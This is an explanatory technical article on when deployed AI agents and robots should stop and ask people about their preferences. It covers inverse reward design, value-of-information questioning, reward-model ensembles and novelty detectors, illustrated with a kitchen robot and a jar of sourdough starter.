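# When an AI System Should Stop and Ask: Preference Queries During Deployment

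## What is a deployment-time preference query, and why leave questions for later?

A deployment-time preference query is a question that an AI system asks a person while doing its real work, because it does not know enough about what that person wants in the current situation. For example, a household robot might ask whether to keep something, or a booking assistant might ask what a customer means by "a later flight". Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and language-model assistants study these queries, often under other names such as clarification or active reward learning.

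Engineers usually specify the goal of an agent (a system that chooses actions toward some end) with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour. In training, the agent adjusts its behaviour in response to examples, feedback or the results of trial and error. Deployment is the period of real use that follows. The homes, roads and customers an agent encounters in deployment differ from those in training, a difference called distribution shift.

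Distribution shift causes trouble for reward functions because designers write them with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours dirt over grass. In use, the robot meets lava, which her reward function scores arbitrarily, and it may drive straight in. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) makes the general point that systems trained by reinforcement learning optimise the features in the reward function and are indifferent to whatever the designer left out.

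As a remedy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating Alice's rule as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. Her training grounds had no lava, so a rule that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the rule she wrote. Both rules are therefore reward hypotheses, meaning rules that fit what the agent has been told or shown. The probabilities the agent gives these hypotheses after taking the evidence into account are its posterior. An agent that still considers both hypotheses possible has a reason to go around the lava or to ask.

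### A jar on the counter

Take a kitchen robot with the instruction to clear the counter. Among the crumbs and wrappers stands a jar of sourdough starter, a live culture of flour and water that a baker may feed for years and that looks a good deal like food gone off. No home in the robot's training data contained one. The robot has two reward hypotheses about the jar, with these payoffs:

| | If the jar is rubbish | If the jar is treasured |
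|---|---|---|
| Discard it | +1 | −20 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

This is reward ambiguity, where plausible hypotheses about the reward assign different values to the available actions. Whether a question is worth asking depends on the posterior and on how disruptive an interruption would be. The jar also makes the situation novel, meaning that it differs from everything in the training data. Novelty is often harmless. For example, a blue sponge is new to a robot that has only seen yellow ones, but people would want it handled the same way. The starter is reward-relevant novelty because it changes which action people would want.

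### Three kinds of ignorance

The robot could have three kinds of gap when dealing with the jar. It has a perception gap if it can't tell whether the jar holds starter or mouldy batter. It has a preference gap if it recognises the starter but doesn't know whether the owner wants it. It has a competence gap if it has been told to move the starter to the fridge but can't grip wet glass reliably.

Each gap needs a different remedy. According to *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a work on verifiable robots, ambiguous intent may call for clarification, an uncertain effect for observation, and an infeasible plan for a different skill. A single confidence score can hide which problem the robot has. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built the distinction between preference and competence into a robot arm. Their system samples several possible movements, predicts the outcome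 of each, and has a vision-language model pick the outcomes that match the instruction, or "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If the model picks only "none of the above", knowing the person's preference won't help, so the robot asks someone to step in and correct its movements, which takes far more effort than answering a question.

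Perception and other matters of fact can be separated from preference by calculation. The program of Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, has a language model write several guesses at the user's goal and estimate, under each guess, how likely each next action is. The total uncertainty about the action, measured as entropy, then splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = disagreement between the guesses + average uncertainty within each guess

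Suppose "later" could equally well mean this evening or tomorrow, and each reading picks out exactly one flight. The readings disagree by one bit, with no uncertainty within either, so the agent should ask the customer. Now suppose every reading leaves the same two flights equally likely to be the right choice because the agent has not looked up which one has seats. The disagreement is zero and the uncertainty within each reading is one bit, so the agent should check the booking system. When both the disagreement and the uncertainty within readings are high, the program asks the user first, because the goal may determine which fact to look up.

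Agents that skip this separation ask users for facts they could look up, or guess at preferences they should ask about. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent asks sensibly about the customer's preference and then asks for a ticket number that it could have looked up. In another, an agent retrieves the reservation and the available flights, never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from a benchmark of retail and airline customer service, and found that 89.1% of the cases concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned the user. The proportion probably does not carry over to a kitchen, because an airline keeps its facts in a database but no database records which jars a family is fond of.

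A single question can mix the kinds. "Is this jar rubbish?" asks both what is in the jar and whether the owner wants it. An owner who replies "it's sourdough starter" has strictly answered only the first part, though most listeners would guess that the owner wants to keep it. Strictly defined, a preference query is one whose answer would change the agent's posterior over reward hypotheses even if the agent already had all the facts about the object and about its own abilities. This definition covers more than questions about taste. *CATWAY* (2026), which sorts robot instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe, lists an unknown preference as just one source of ambiguity, alongside several objects that match the description, a missing parameter, a vague destination, and an unspecified order or scope. All of these concern what the speaker wants, so any of them can call for a preference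 query.

Many gaps in an instruction don't require a question. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) sorts 1,000 ambiguous tasks for a kitchen robot by what the robot should do about them. Preferences make up 42%, and for these a good robot should always ask. If it is told to pour coffee into "a mug" and there are a glass mug and a ceramic mug on the counter, it can't work out which one the person wants. Common-sense gaps make up 42.5% and safety gaps 15.5%, and for these it should ask sparingly. People don't expect to be asked whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and Ivanova and colleagues hold that someone who prefers them unwashed should say so. That convention is risky in a case like the starter, where the common-sense rule "throw out what has gone off" gives the wrong answer.

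### From trigger to fallback

An agent that can ask questions repeats a cycle in which a trigger determines whether it asks now or continues alone. If it asks, it updates on the answer and then acts, or uses a fallback if no answer arrives. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) implements most of this cycle for a robot arm that has to push a yellow cup to a spot that only the person knows.

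The robot keeps a posterior over the possible spots. At each step it generates candidate questions, each asking for a choice between two movements. For every possible reply, it works out the new posterior and how much better it could then expect to do. That expected gain is the expected value of information, or EVOI. The robot asks the question with the highest EVOI if that value exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise it carries on.

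To update on the reply, the robot multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that a person with that goal would have given that reply, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Myers and colleagues do not assume that people answer perfectly. In their model the chance that a person picks movement 1 over movement 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the long-run rewards of the two movements under the person's true goal, and β sets how accurate people are. With β = 1 and a gap of 2 in favour of movement 1, the person picks it 88% of the time. With no gap the reply is a coin toss and carries no information. The robot then takes the action with the best average value under the new posterior, and the cycle begins again.

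Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the same cycle to language-model assistants. The posterior becomes a short, weighted list of possible intentions written in words, and the assistant simulates the user's replies before deciding whether to ask. They also add a branch that earlier designs left out, in which the assistant acts and the user objects afterwards. When objecting takes little effort, asking first often gains nothing. They tested the method on the household tasks of *ADAPT* (2025), where users have preferences that the stated goal omits, such as dairy-free milk. It satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. A language model simulated the users, so the figures do not measure how real people react to being asked.

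Correcting an agent afterward works only if its action can be undone. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, includes reversibility in the decision to act, because a slightly uncertain action may be worth attempting if the agent can reverse it but unacceptable at the same level of uncertainty if it cannot. For example, the agent can undo moving the jar to a shelf but not emptying it down the sink.

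Myers and colleagues treat the reply as instantaneous, so their robot needs no rule for what to do when nobody answers. But real owners go out or ignore their phones. Latency is the time between question and answer, and the fallback is what the agent does when it is unsure and has no answer. For safety-critical settings, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends conservative behaviour or human review when preferences are uncertain. In the kitchen, the conservative choice is easy to find: the robot clears everything else and leaves the jar, for a payoff of 0.

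### Why not settle it all beforehand?

An owner would struggle to state every preference on the first day, partly because there are so many. To build their kitchen scenes, Ivanova and colleagues drew up a list of more than 750 foods and kitchen items. An owner deciding which of 750 items may go together would have about 281,000 pairs to consider, even without accounting for guests or the time of day. Another obstacle is that people can attend to only so much at once, so their teaching captures some aspects of a task better than others. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from this observation. More teaching of the same kind would again rely on the person to convey the parts they had already struggled to convey.

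Most of those answers would also go unused. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that pinning down every parameter of a reward function can be wasteful, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. It proposes asking only until the learned reward function yields the right behaviour, which makes early questioning much more efficient. But someone still has to know which behaviour will matter, and during deployment the assistant can see this from the situation, because the counter holds this jar and not the other 749 things. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) also notes that a user may have no fixed preference between two actions, or may decide on grounds that the assistant has no access to.

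The number of questions and the waste are problems of effort, and a patient owner with a good questionnaire could reduce both. Unforeseen situations are a harder obstacle. Alice left out lava because she never thought of it, so she would have left it out of a longer questionnaire too.

### Asking early about imagined situations

One way around Alice's blind spot is to have a program generate hypothetical situations for her to judge. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that asks people about synthesised behaviour before deployment. ReQueST first uses recorded experience to learn a generative model of what situations look like and how actions change them. It then generates short imaginary episodes, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict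 the labels, and the process repeats until the person is satisfied. An agent is deployed with the learned reward only after that.

The program composes each episode to maximise a usefulness score plus a weighted term for realism. It uses four such scores:

- disagreement among the networks, which finds cases they cannot settle;
- high predicted reward, which shows the person what the networks currently take to be good behaviour;
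- low predicted reward, which brings in dangerous states that ordinary experience seldom contains;
- distance from everything labelled so far.

Questions about high predicted reward can expose a fault that a later question may never reach. In one test, an agent had to cross a square to a goal region while avoiding a trap. The early examples showed neutral ground in the lower left and good ground further up and to the right, inside the goal. The networks confidently extrapolated that going past the goal, still further up and right, was even better, although that area was far from any training example. A trigger that depends on hypotheses disagreeing will not fire when they share a mistake. ReQueST searched for the highest predicted reward, reached the far corner, and received the label "neutral". However, in Reddy and colleagues' ablation on this task, dropping only the high-reward questions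 did not reduce final accuracy, while dropping the disagreement questions did.

Asking early has other advantages over asking late. The person can judge a hypothetical crash, take time over the answer, and see what the reward model has learned before it can cause harm. In the navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods, which asked only about behaviour from the training environment, recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

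These first results came from simulated users who labelled according to the true reward function. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with paid human contractors in a three-dimensional world where an agent gathers apples near a cliff edge. The agent committed 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts than one trained by standard reinforcement learning. Training it for one task in one small arena took 160 person-hours of careful exploration, used to train the generative model, and 10 person-hours of feedback.

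The deeper limit is that ReQueST can ask only about what its generative model can produce. In a test with handwritten digits, the agent trained on 5 to 9 and then faced 0 to 4, but Reddy and colleagues had trained the generative model on all ten digits, so it could already produce the "new" ones. In the navigation task, the program could likewise place a question anywhere on the map, including at the trap. A generative model built from homes without sourdough could produce something like the jar only by luck, and the owner, seeing an odd container of grey paste out of context, might well label it rubbish. At deployment the jar is already on the counter, so the generative model doesn't have to produce it. The robot still has to recognize that something about the jar is unfamiliar, and if its vision system classifies the jar as a dirty dish, it won't ask the owner.

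## How does an agent find out that its reward hypotheses disagree?

An agent can notice that its reward hypotheses disagree only if it has more than one, but designers usually give it just one reward function. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with Alice and the lava, starts from the reward function the designer wrote and infers which others the designer might have meant.

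### What a written reward reveals

The method assumes that Alice chose her reward function because it makes the robot behave well in the places she had in mind. It describes a stretch of behaviour, called a trajectory and written ξ, by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses. A reward function gives each feature a weight, and the trajectory's score is the weighted sum. Alice wrote the weights w̃. The weights that would express what she wants, w*, are unknown. The chance that she writes w̃ is

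P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and w*ᵀφ(ξ) is the weighted sum. M̃ is the training environment, and π(ξ | w̃, M̃) is the probability that a robot with the weights w̃ follows trajectory ξ there. E averages over those trajectories. The exponent is therefore larger when the robot's behavior in training better matches what Alice really wants. As in Myers and colleagues' model of people's replies, β sets how accurate the person is. At β = 0, Alice writes weights at random.

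The robot then runs this model backwards with Bayes' rule. For any candidate weights w, the posterior is

P(w = w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ [ exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w) ] · P(w), where Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β wᵀφ̃) dw̃

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w beforehand. Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written, each with its own φ̃. If we did not divide by Z̃(w), a candidate that scores all behaviour highly would look like a good explanation of her choice.

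Z̃(w) is hard to compute because the robot would have to plan its behaviour under every reward function Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One replaces the full set of reward functions with a random sample. The other treats the training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers the weights from those demonstrations.

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid of terrain squares. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps add 5% lava. In the more realistic versions, the written reward gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A training route that crosses six squares of dirt and one of grass before reaching the target scores 0.6 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.4. A candidate reward that also gives lava a weight of −10 produces the same score, because the route contains no lava. The two rewards agree on every other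 training route too, so Z̃(w) is also the same for both. If the robot started out assigning equal probability to lava weights of 0 and −10, it still does. A weight of +10, which would reward the robot for crossing lava, also remains possible.

Now put the robot on a map where the direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and the detour crosses four of dirt and three of grass:

| | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −10 |
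|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 1.4 | −8.6 |
| Around by the grass | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best route depends on which hypothesis is correct, and the robot can compute this without knowing anything about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the posterior to plan cautiously, and proposed asking the designer follow-up questions as the next step.

In the calculation above, the robot has a built-in feature for lava, which the harder versions remove. Each type of terrain produces 50 noisy sensor readings, and in one version the reward is a weighted sum of those readings. Lava's readings are unlike those of the other terrains, so many sets of weights that agree on the rewards for dirt, grass and the target still disagree on the reward for lava.

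Hypotheses can also come apart over familiar features in a new combination. In another version of Lavaland, the robot has two sensors, each of which labels a square as grass, dirt or target. In training they always agree, so it makes no difference how the reward divides its weight between them. On the test map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. If a share s of the weight rests on the sensor that reports "target", the square scores

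s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−0.2) = 1.2s − 0.2

That is anywhere from −0.2 to +1, and the training map gives no reason to prefer one value of s. A kitchen robot could have the same problem with the sourdough starter, which smells sour but is wanted, if everything sour-smelling in its training homes was unwanted.

### Turning the posterior into a question

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the posterior to choose questions for the designer. In its example, Alice is building a flight-booking agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she writes penalties only for price and stopovers. The agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight, so she never notices the omission. Her choice shows that this flight was the best on offer, but it does not show how she ranks the others.

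The agent shows Alice two reward functions, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, the agent learns that she minds flying overnight more than paying an extra $2. It picks questions by expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The subtraction removes questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice would waver.

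In simulations with 20 features, an agent that asked as few as five small questions like this made better choices in new environments than one using standard inverse reward design. The simulated Alice answered according to the same model of human error that the agent assumed, which favors the method. All the questions also concerned the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues point out that such questions cannot reveal the weight of a feature missing from that environment, such as lava, which does not appear on Lavaland's training map.

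### Different scores, same best action

A trigger needs a measure of disagreement. The spread of the scores is the obvious choice, but it can send the agent to the wrong question. Suppose the kitchen robot finds a mouldy crust and a half-finished drink, and leaving either of them alone scores 0:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Gap | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the crust | +1 | +10 | 9 | Discard under both |
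| Discard the drink | +1 | −1 | 2 | Discard under A, leave under B |

An agent that used the gap to decide when to ask would ask about the crust before the drink, even though the answer about the crust changes nothing. The decision to ask should depend on whether the hypotheses lead to different actions and how much the agent loses by following the wrong hypothesis.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a rule on that loss. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and demonstrations leave rivals too. A person who puts a vase in the middle of a table may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or just above a particular cup. The robot samples many reward functions from its posterior and plans with the most probable one. For each sampled reward R and each situation s, it then calculates

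loss = V*(s) − V(s)

where V*(s) is the best long-run reward available from s according to R, and V(s) is what the robot's current plan would earn by the same standard. It sorts the losses for each situation and estimates the value that 95% of them do not exceed, known as the value at risk. The situation with the highest value at risk becomes the next question. Once the highest falls below a set limit, the robot stops asking.

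The risk-aware rule avoids some of the wasted questions that an earlier method produced. Under that method, the robot questioned the demonstrator wherever its hypotheses disagreed most about the best action. In a small grid of coloured squares, it asked its second question beside a blue square that every route from there had to cross. Under the risk-aware rule, it asked beside a yellow square that it could avoid. In simulated grids with 48 features, the rule reduced losses faster than either the earlier method or random questions. In a simulated table-setting task, the robot also placed vases and spoons more accurately with the rule than with random questions. When a person critiqued whole trajectories instead, the robot learned more per question with a rival method based on information gain, but that method took about 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds for the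 risk-aware rule.

However, a percentile can miss a rare but large loss. Suppose the robot assigns a 3% probability to the jar of starter being treasured, and the payoffs are the same as before. Discarding the jar then has the highest expected payoff, 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37. The loss is zero under 97% of the posterior, so the 95% value at risk is also zero, and the robot throws the jar away without asking.

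### Questions that stand in the way of a plan

The robot and its owner may also differ about what the robot can do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats a written reward function as a product of the user's beliefs about the robot. The user expects certain states to occur and others not to, and writes a reward function that would achieve this if those beliefs were correct. For example, an owner who believes the robot can't reach the top shelf won't tell it to leave that shelf alone.

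Their method uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints, to work backwards from the reward to the expectations. It first plans in the user's picture of the world. It then lists the states that no optimal plan visits there as possibly forbidden, and the states that every optimal plan visits as possible goals. Both lists are deliberately too long, since some states, for example, go unvisited only because they are out of the way.

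The method then turns to the world as the robot knows it. Its variables x(s, a) record how often a plan takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. For each listed state i it adds a variable dᵢ, which is zero if the plan respects the possible expectation and positive if the plan breaks it. The program then looks for the plan that minimises

Σ dᵢ

subject to the rules of how the robot can move. If the total is zero, the plan satisfies every expectation the user might have, and the robot proceeds without a question. Otherwise the states with positive dᵢ are the ones to ask about: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" Each answer becomes a firm constraint or removes the state from the list, and the program runs again. A state that the robot can easily avoid never prompts a question, however unsure the robot is about it.

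Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of grid, including mazes, puddles and a moving walkway that the user doesn't know about. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, on grids of up to 144 squares. The method satisfied every expectation, which is guaranteed if the answers are true and the method is given the user's correct picture of the world. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between about one and six expectations on average. The comparison is uneven because the simplified version computed no posterior and could not ask questions. Requiring the user's picture of the world is also a strong assumption, since few households could write theirs down.

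Mechergui and Sreedharan also object to the idea that there is a single true reward for the robot to find. They imagine a user who has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state. This user would reject any reward that makes the robot press the correct switch and approve only rewards that make it press the other. The argument depends on rewarding the robot for pressing a particular switch. If the reward were for reaching the safe state, the mix-up would not matter, because the robot knows where the switches lead. The example is therefore a reason to define rewards over outcomes where possible, and it is a weaker objection to inverse reward design than it first appears.

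### Rival hypotheses in learned reward models

The systems described so far work with a modest number of features or states. For language models and many newer robots, the reward function is a neural network, called a reward model, that learns from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Engineers can't compute an exact posterior over millions of network weights, so they usually train an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights. Each model serves as one reward hypothesis.

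The reward models in an ensemble can give very different scores and still agree on which output is better. They learn from comparisons, which show only which of two outputs is better, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its preferences. One model may score two replies at 2 and 1 while another scores them at 102 and 101. The scores are far apart, but both models prefer the first reply by the same margin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, corrects for this by centring each model's scores around zero. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the most common uncertainty-based rule measures how much the members' predicted choices vary, so the constants cancel out.

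Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid the constants by training one model to compare two replies directly. They use the same model to estimate how poorly its training comparisons cover a new pair. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system passes the pair to a slower, more capable language model to judge. The trigger would work the same way if the judge were a person.

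On a benchmark of deliberately difficult comparisons, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time and the judge 88.1%. Sending the judge the 44% of pairs that the reward model was most uncertain about raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. The trigger therefore found useful questions, but it missed about 30% of the possible improvement because the reward model was wrong about some pairs without being uncertain enough for them to be sent.

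A narrow margin between two scores is a much poorer signal of when to ask than a wide range of uncertainty around each score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared ways to choose which of a language model's grades to check against a better source, when only a quarter of the cases could be checked. Checking the cases with the closest scores captured 5% of the possible gain. Asking the model for a range around each score, and checking the cases with the widest ranges, captured 26%. Two replies can score almost the same because the model is unsure which is better, or because they are about equally good, in which case a question achieves little.

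No method of generating the hypotheses is clearly best. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles with a Bayesian method and with dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble. The ranking depended on the dataset and on the model's size and earlier training. Starting from a network already trained to judge replies often mattered more than the choice of method. Gains leveled off as models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

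### Making the hypotheses differ

Ensemble members can share a mistake, because they learn from the same data and tend to settle on the same easy pattern. If all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a program can label every picture correctly by using either the animal or the ground, and every member of an ordinary ensemble may rely on the ground. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats disagreement between members as only the visible part of a language model's uncertainty. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) address the problem by training for disagreement.

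The DivDis method gives one network several output heads, each a separate hypothesis. All the heads must label the training pictures correctly, but their predictions must be statistically independent on unlabelled pictures from the place where the system will work, which include cows in the desert. Requiring independence works better than requiring opposite answers, because a head that always contradicts one that relies on the ground is also relying on the ground. The program then asks a person to label the pictures on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

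One test of DivDis used photographs of birds, with training pictures that showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land. DivDis with two heads and 16 questions reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, while an ordinary ensemble reached 34.8% on its own worst combination. Allowing the ensemble the same kind of questions raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither of its members had learned to classify by the bird and choosing between them made little difference.

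DivDis classifies images rather than learning rewards, but a successor, HyRe, applies part of its idea to reward models. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attached 100 small heads to a reward model and used fixed random networks to keep the heads different from one another. A new user labels a few comparisons, and each head's weight becomes proportional to e^(−number of mistakes), so a head with two mistakes counts about 14% as much as a head with none. The comparisons can be chosen at random or because the heads disagree on them.

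The improvement varied widely. On prompts that a model should decline to answer, five labelled examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 69.1%. Across a whole standard benchmark, five examples per category of data raised a small reward model's accuracy only from 88.4% to 88.5%, and ten raised it to 89.7%. The best possible weighting of the same heads would have reached 93.1%, so the ensemble contained better hypotheses than a few examples could identify. On four other datasets, where the data had changed in ways unrelated to preference, reweighting did no better than a plain average. Lee and colleagues suspect that none of the heads came close to the right behaviour on those datasets.

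### When the true reward is not among the hypotheses

None of these methods can help much if every hypothesis the agent can represent is far from what people want. For example, a Lavaland robot might perceive terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Its hypotheses would be weighted sums of those amounts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that probably none would represent the true reward well.

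The colours on their map show how badly this can go. The target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. In RGB, pure yellow is exactly pure red plus pure green, so every weighted sum obeys

score of target = score of lava + score of grass

If the target scores +1 and grass scores −0.2, lava must score +1.2. Every hypothesis that assigns grass a negative reward ranks lava above the target. The robot therefore finds no disagreement on this point and heads for the lava. More training on grass and targets would only make it more confident in this ranking.

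Mindermann and colleagues produced the same effect in an experiment. They gave the simulated user a reward in which the value of one feature depends on another, but had the agent assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features. As the user answered questions, the agent's uncertainty fell to a low level, but it still chose poorly in new environments. An agent that allowed for interactions between features did much better, even though its questions still used weighted sums, so an agent can consider a broad set of hypotheses while asking simple questions.

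But considering a broad set of reward functions can lead to needless questions. If an agent considers every conceivable reward function, some will assign a high value to a blue sponge, and the agent will have grounds to ask about it. The designer has to rule out such hypotheses or give them very low probability, which requires some idea in advance of what people care about.

Perception can also remove a distinction before the reward hypotheses are applied. In one version of Lavaland, a classifier labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends only on the label. If the classifier labels a lava square "target", every hypothesis scores it as a target. Similarly, if the kitchen robot mistook the jar of starter for a dirty dish, every hypothesis would treat it as washing-up.

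## How does an agent notice something new, and why do deep detectors miss what matters?

An agent may have reason to ask about the jar of starter even when its reward hypotheses all agree, if it can tell that it has never seen such a jar. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to identify such cases by scoring how much an input differs from the training data. The agent asks when the score is high enough. The detector needs no reward hypotheses, and designers can build it without examples of the unfamiliar inputs it should detect.

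### Scoring novelty

Most detectors don't compare raw images. They compare features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image on the way to its output. One simple score is distance. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, describe a widely used version called the Mahalanobis method. It takes the feature list z of a new image and measures how far it lies from μₖ, the average feature list of each known class k:

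dₖ² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Σ measures how much the features vary, and vary together, in the training data. Multiplying by its inverse makes a deviation count for less in a feature that normally varies a lot. For uncorrelated features, a deviation of 2 units adds 4 to the squared distance if the feature's variance is 1, but only 1 if the variance is 4. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class.

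Density methods fit a probability distribution to the training data and treat low probability as a sign of novelty. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large rebuilding error is also a sign of novelty.

Deep support vector data description, or Deep-SVDD, trains a network φ specifically for the job. The designer fixes a centre c, and training minimises the average of

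‖φ(x) − c‖²

over normal inputs x. The network learns to place normal data inside a small sphere, and an input that lands far from the centre counts as novel. The network could cheat by sending every possible input to c, so designers restrict it, for instance by removing the constant terms that would let it output c regardless of the input. Even then, nothing in the training makes the network respond to differences that normal data never show.

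Random network distillation (RND) uses a network g with fixed random weights. A predictor network f learns to reproduce g's outputs on the training data, and the novelty score is its error, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. Because g's outputs vary arbitrarily with the input, f can learn them only from examples, so it imitates g well near the training data and usually badly elsewhere.

An ensemble can also detect novelty through disagreement among its members, because training makes them agree where there are examples but doesn't constrain them elsewhere.

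### From a score to an alarm

To turn a score into a trigger, designers run the detector on familiar data that it did not train on and set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of familiar inputs trigger a question, so a kitchen robot that examines 400 familiar objects a day would ask roughly four needless questions. The percentile fixes only this false alarm rate. How many novel objects the robot catches depends on their scores, which designers cannot learn from familiar data.

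A robot that checks at every step is more likely to raise a false alarm during a task. If a task takes 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring steps resemble each other, but it can still be far above 1%. A better method is to record the highest score from each of n successful practice runs and set the threshold at the largest of these scores. A new run of the same kind exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. The false alarm rate per run is at most about 9% with ten practice runs and 2% with fifty.

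### Combining novelty with uncertainty about actions

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system designed to reduce alarms about harmless novelty. FIPER monitors a robot that learned from human demonstrations. It applies RND to the features that the robot's control program computes from camera images. It also has the program generate many candidate movements for the same view and measures how uncertain they are.

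FIPER uses entropy instead of variance for that measurement. If half of the candidate movements pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their variance is large even though both plans are good. Their entropy stays fairly low because the movements fall into two tight groups. Scattered movements have high entropy. FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the last few steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

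Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They provoked failures by changing the sizes, shapes or starting positions of objects. The results depended heavily on how they combined the scores and set the thresholds:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs without an alarm |
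|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores high, stricter threshold | 72% | 84% |
| Either score high, sensitive threshold | 100% | 5% |

FIPER with the sensitive threshold raised its correct alarms, on average, 30% of the way through the time allowed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two percentages in the top row, was 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. RND alone reached 67% and entropy alone 74%. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, but the proof covers only successful runs like those used for calibration, and not the sensitive threshold.

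FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, so a robot can ignore novelty that it can cope with. That makes sense for predicting failure, but it can suppress a preference query. A robot that has learned to discard anything resembling spoiled food might plan to bin the jar of starter with no scatter in its movements. Its entropy would be low, FIPER would raise no alarm, and the run would look like a success.

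Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, use progress instead of novelty as the signal. They worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to estimate what fraction of the task remains. The detector compares that estimate with the clock:

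alarm score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t / usual duration)

Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps. At step 60, 0.40 of the task should remain. If the probe reads 0.75, the alarm score is the difference, 0.35, and the robot has probably stalled.

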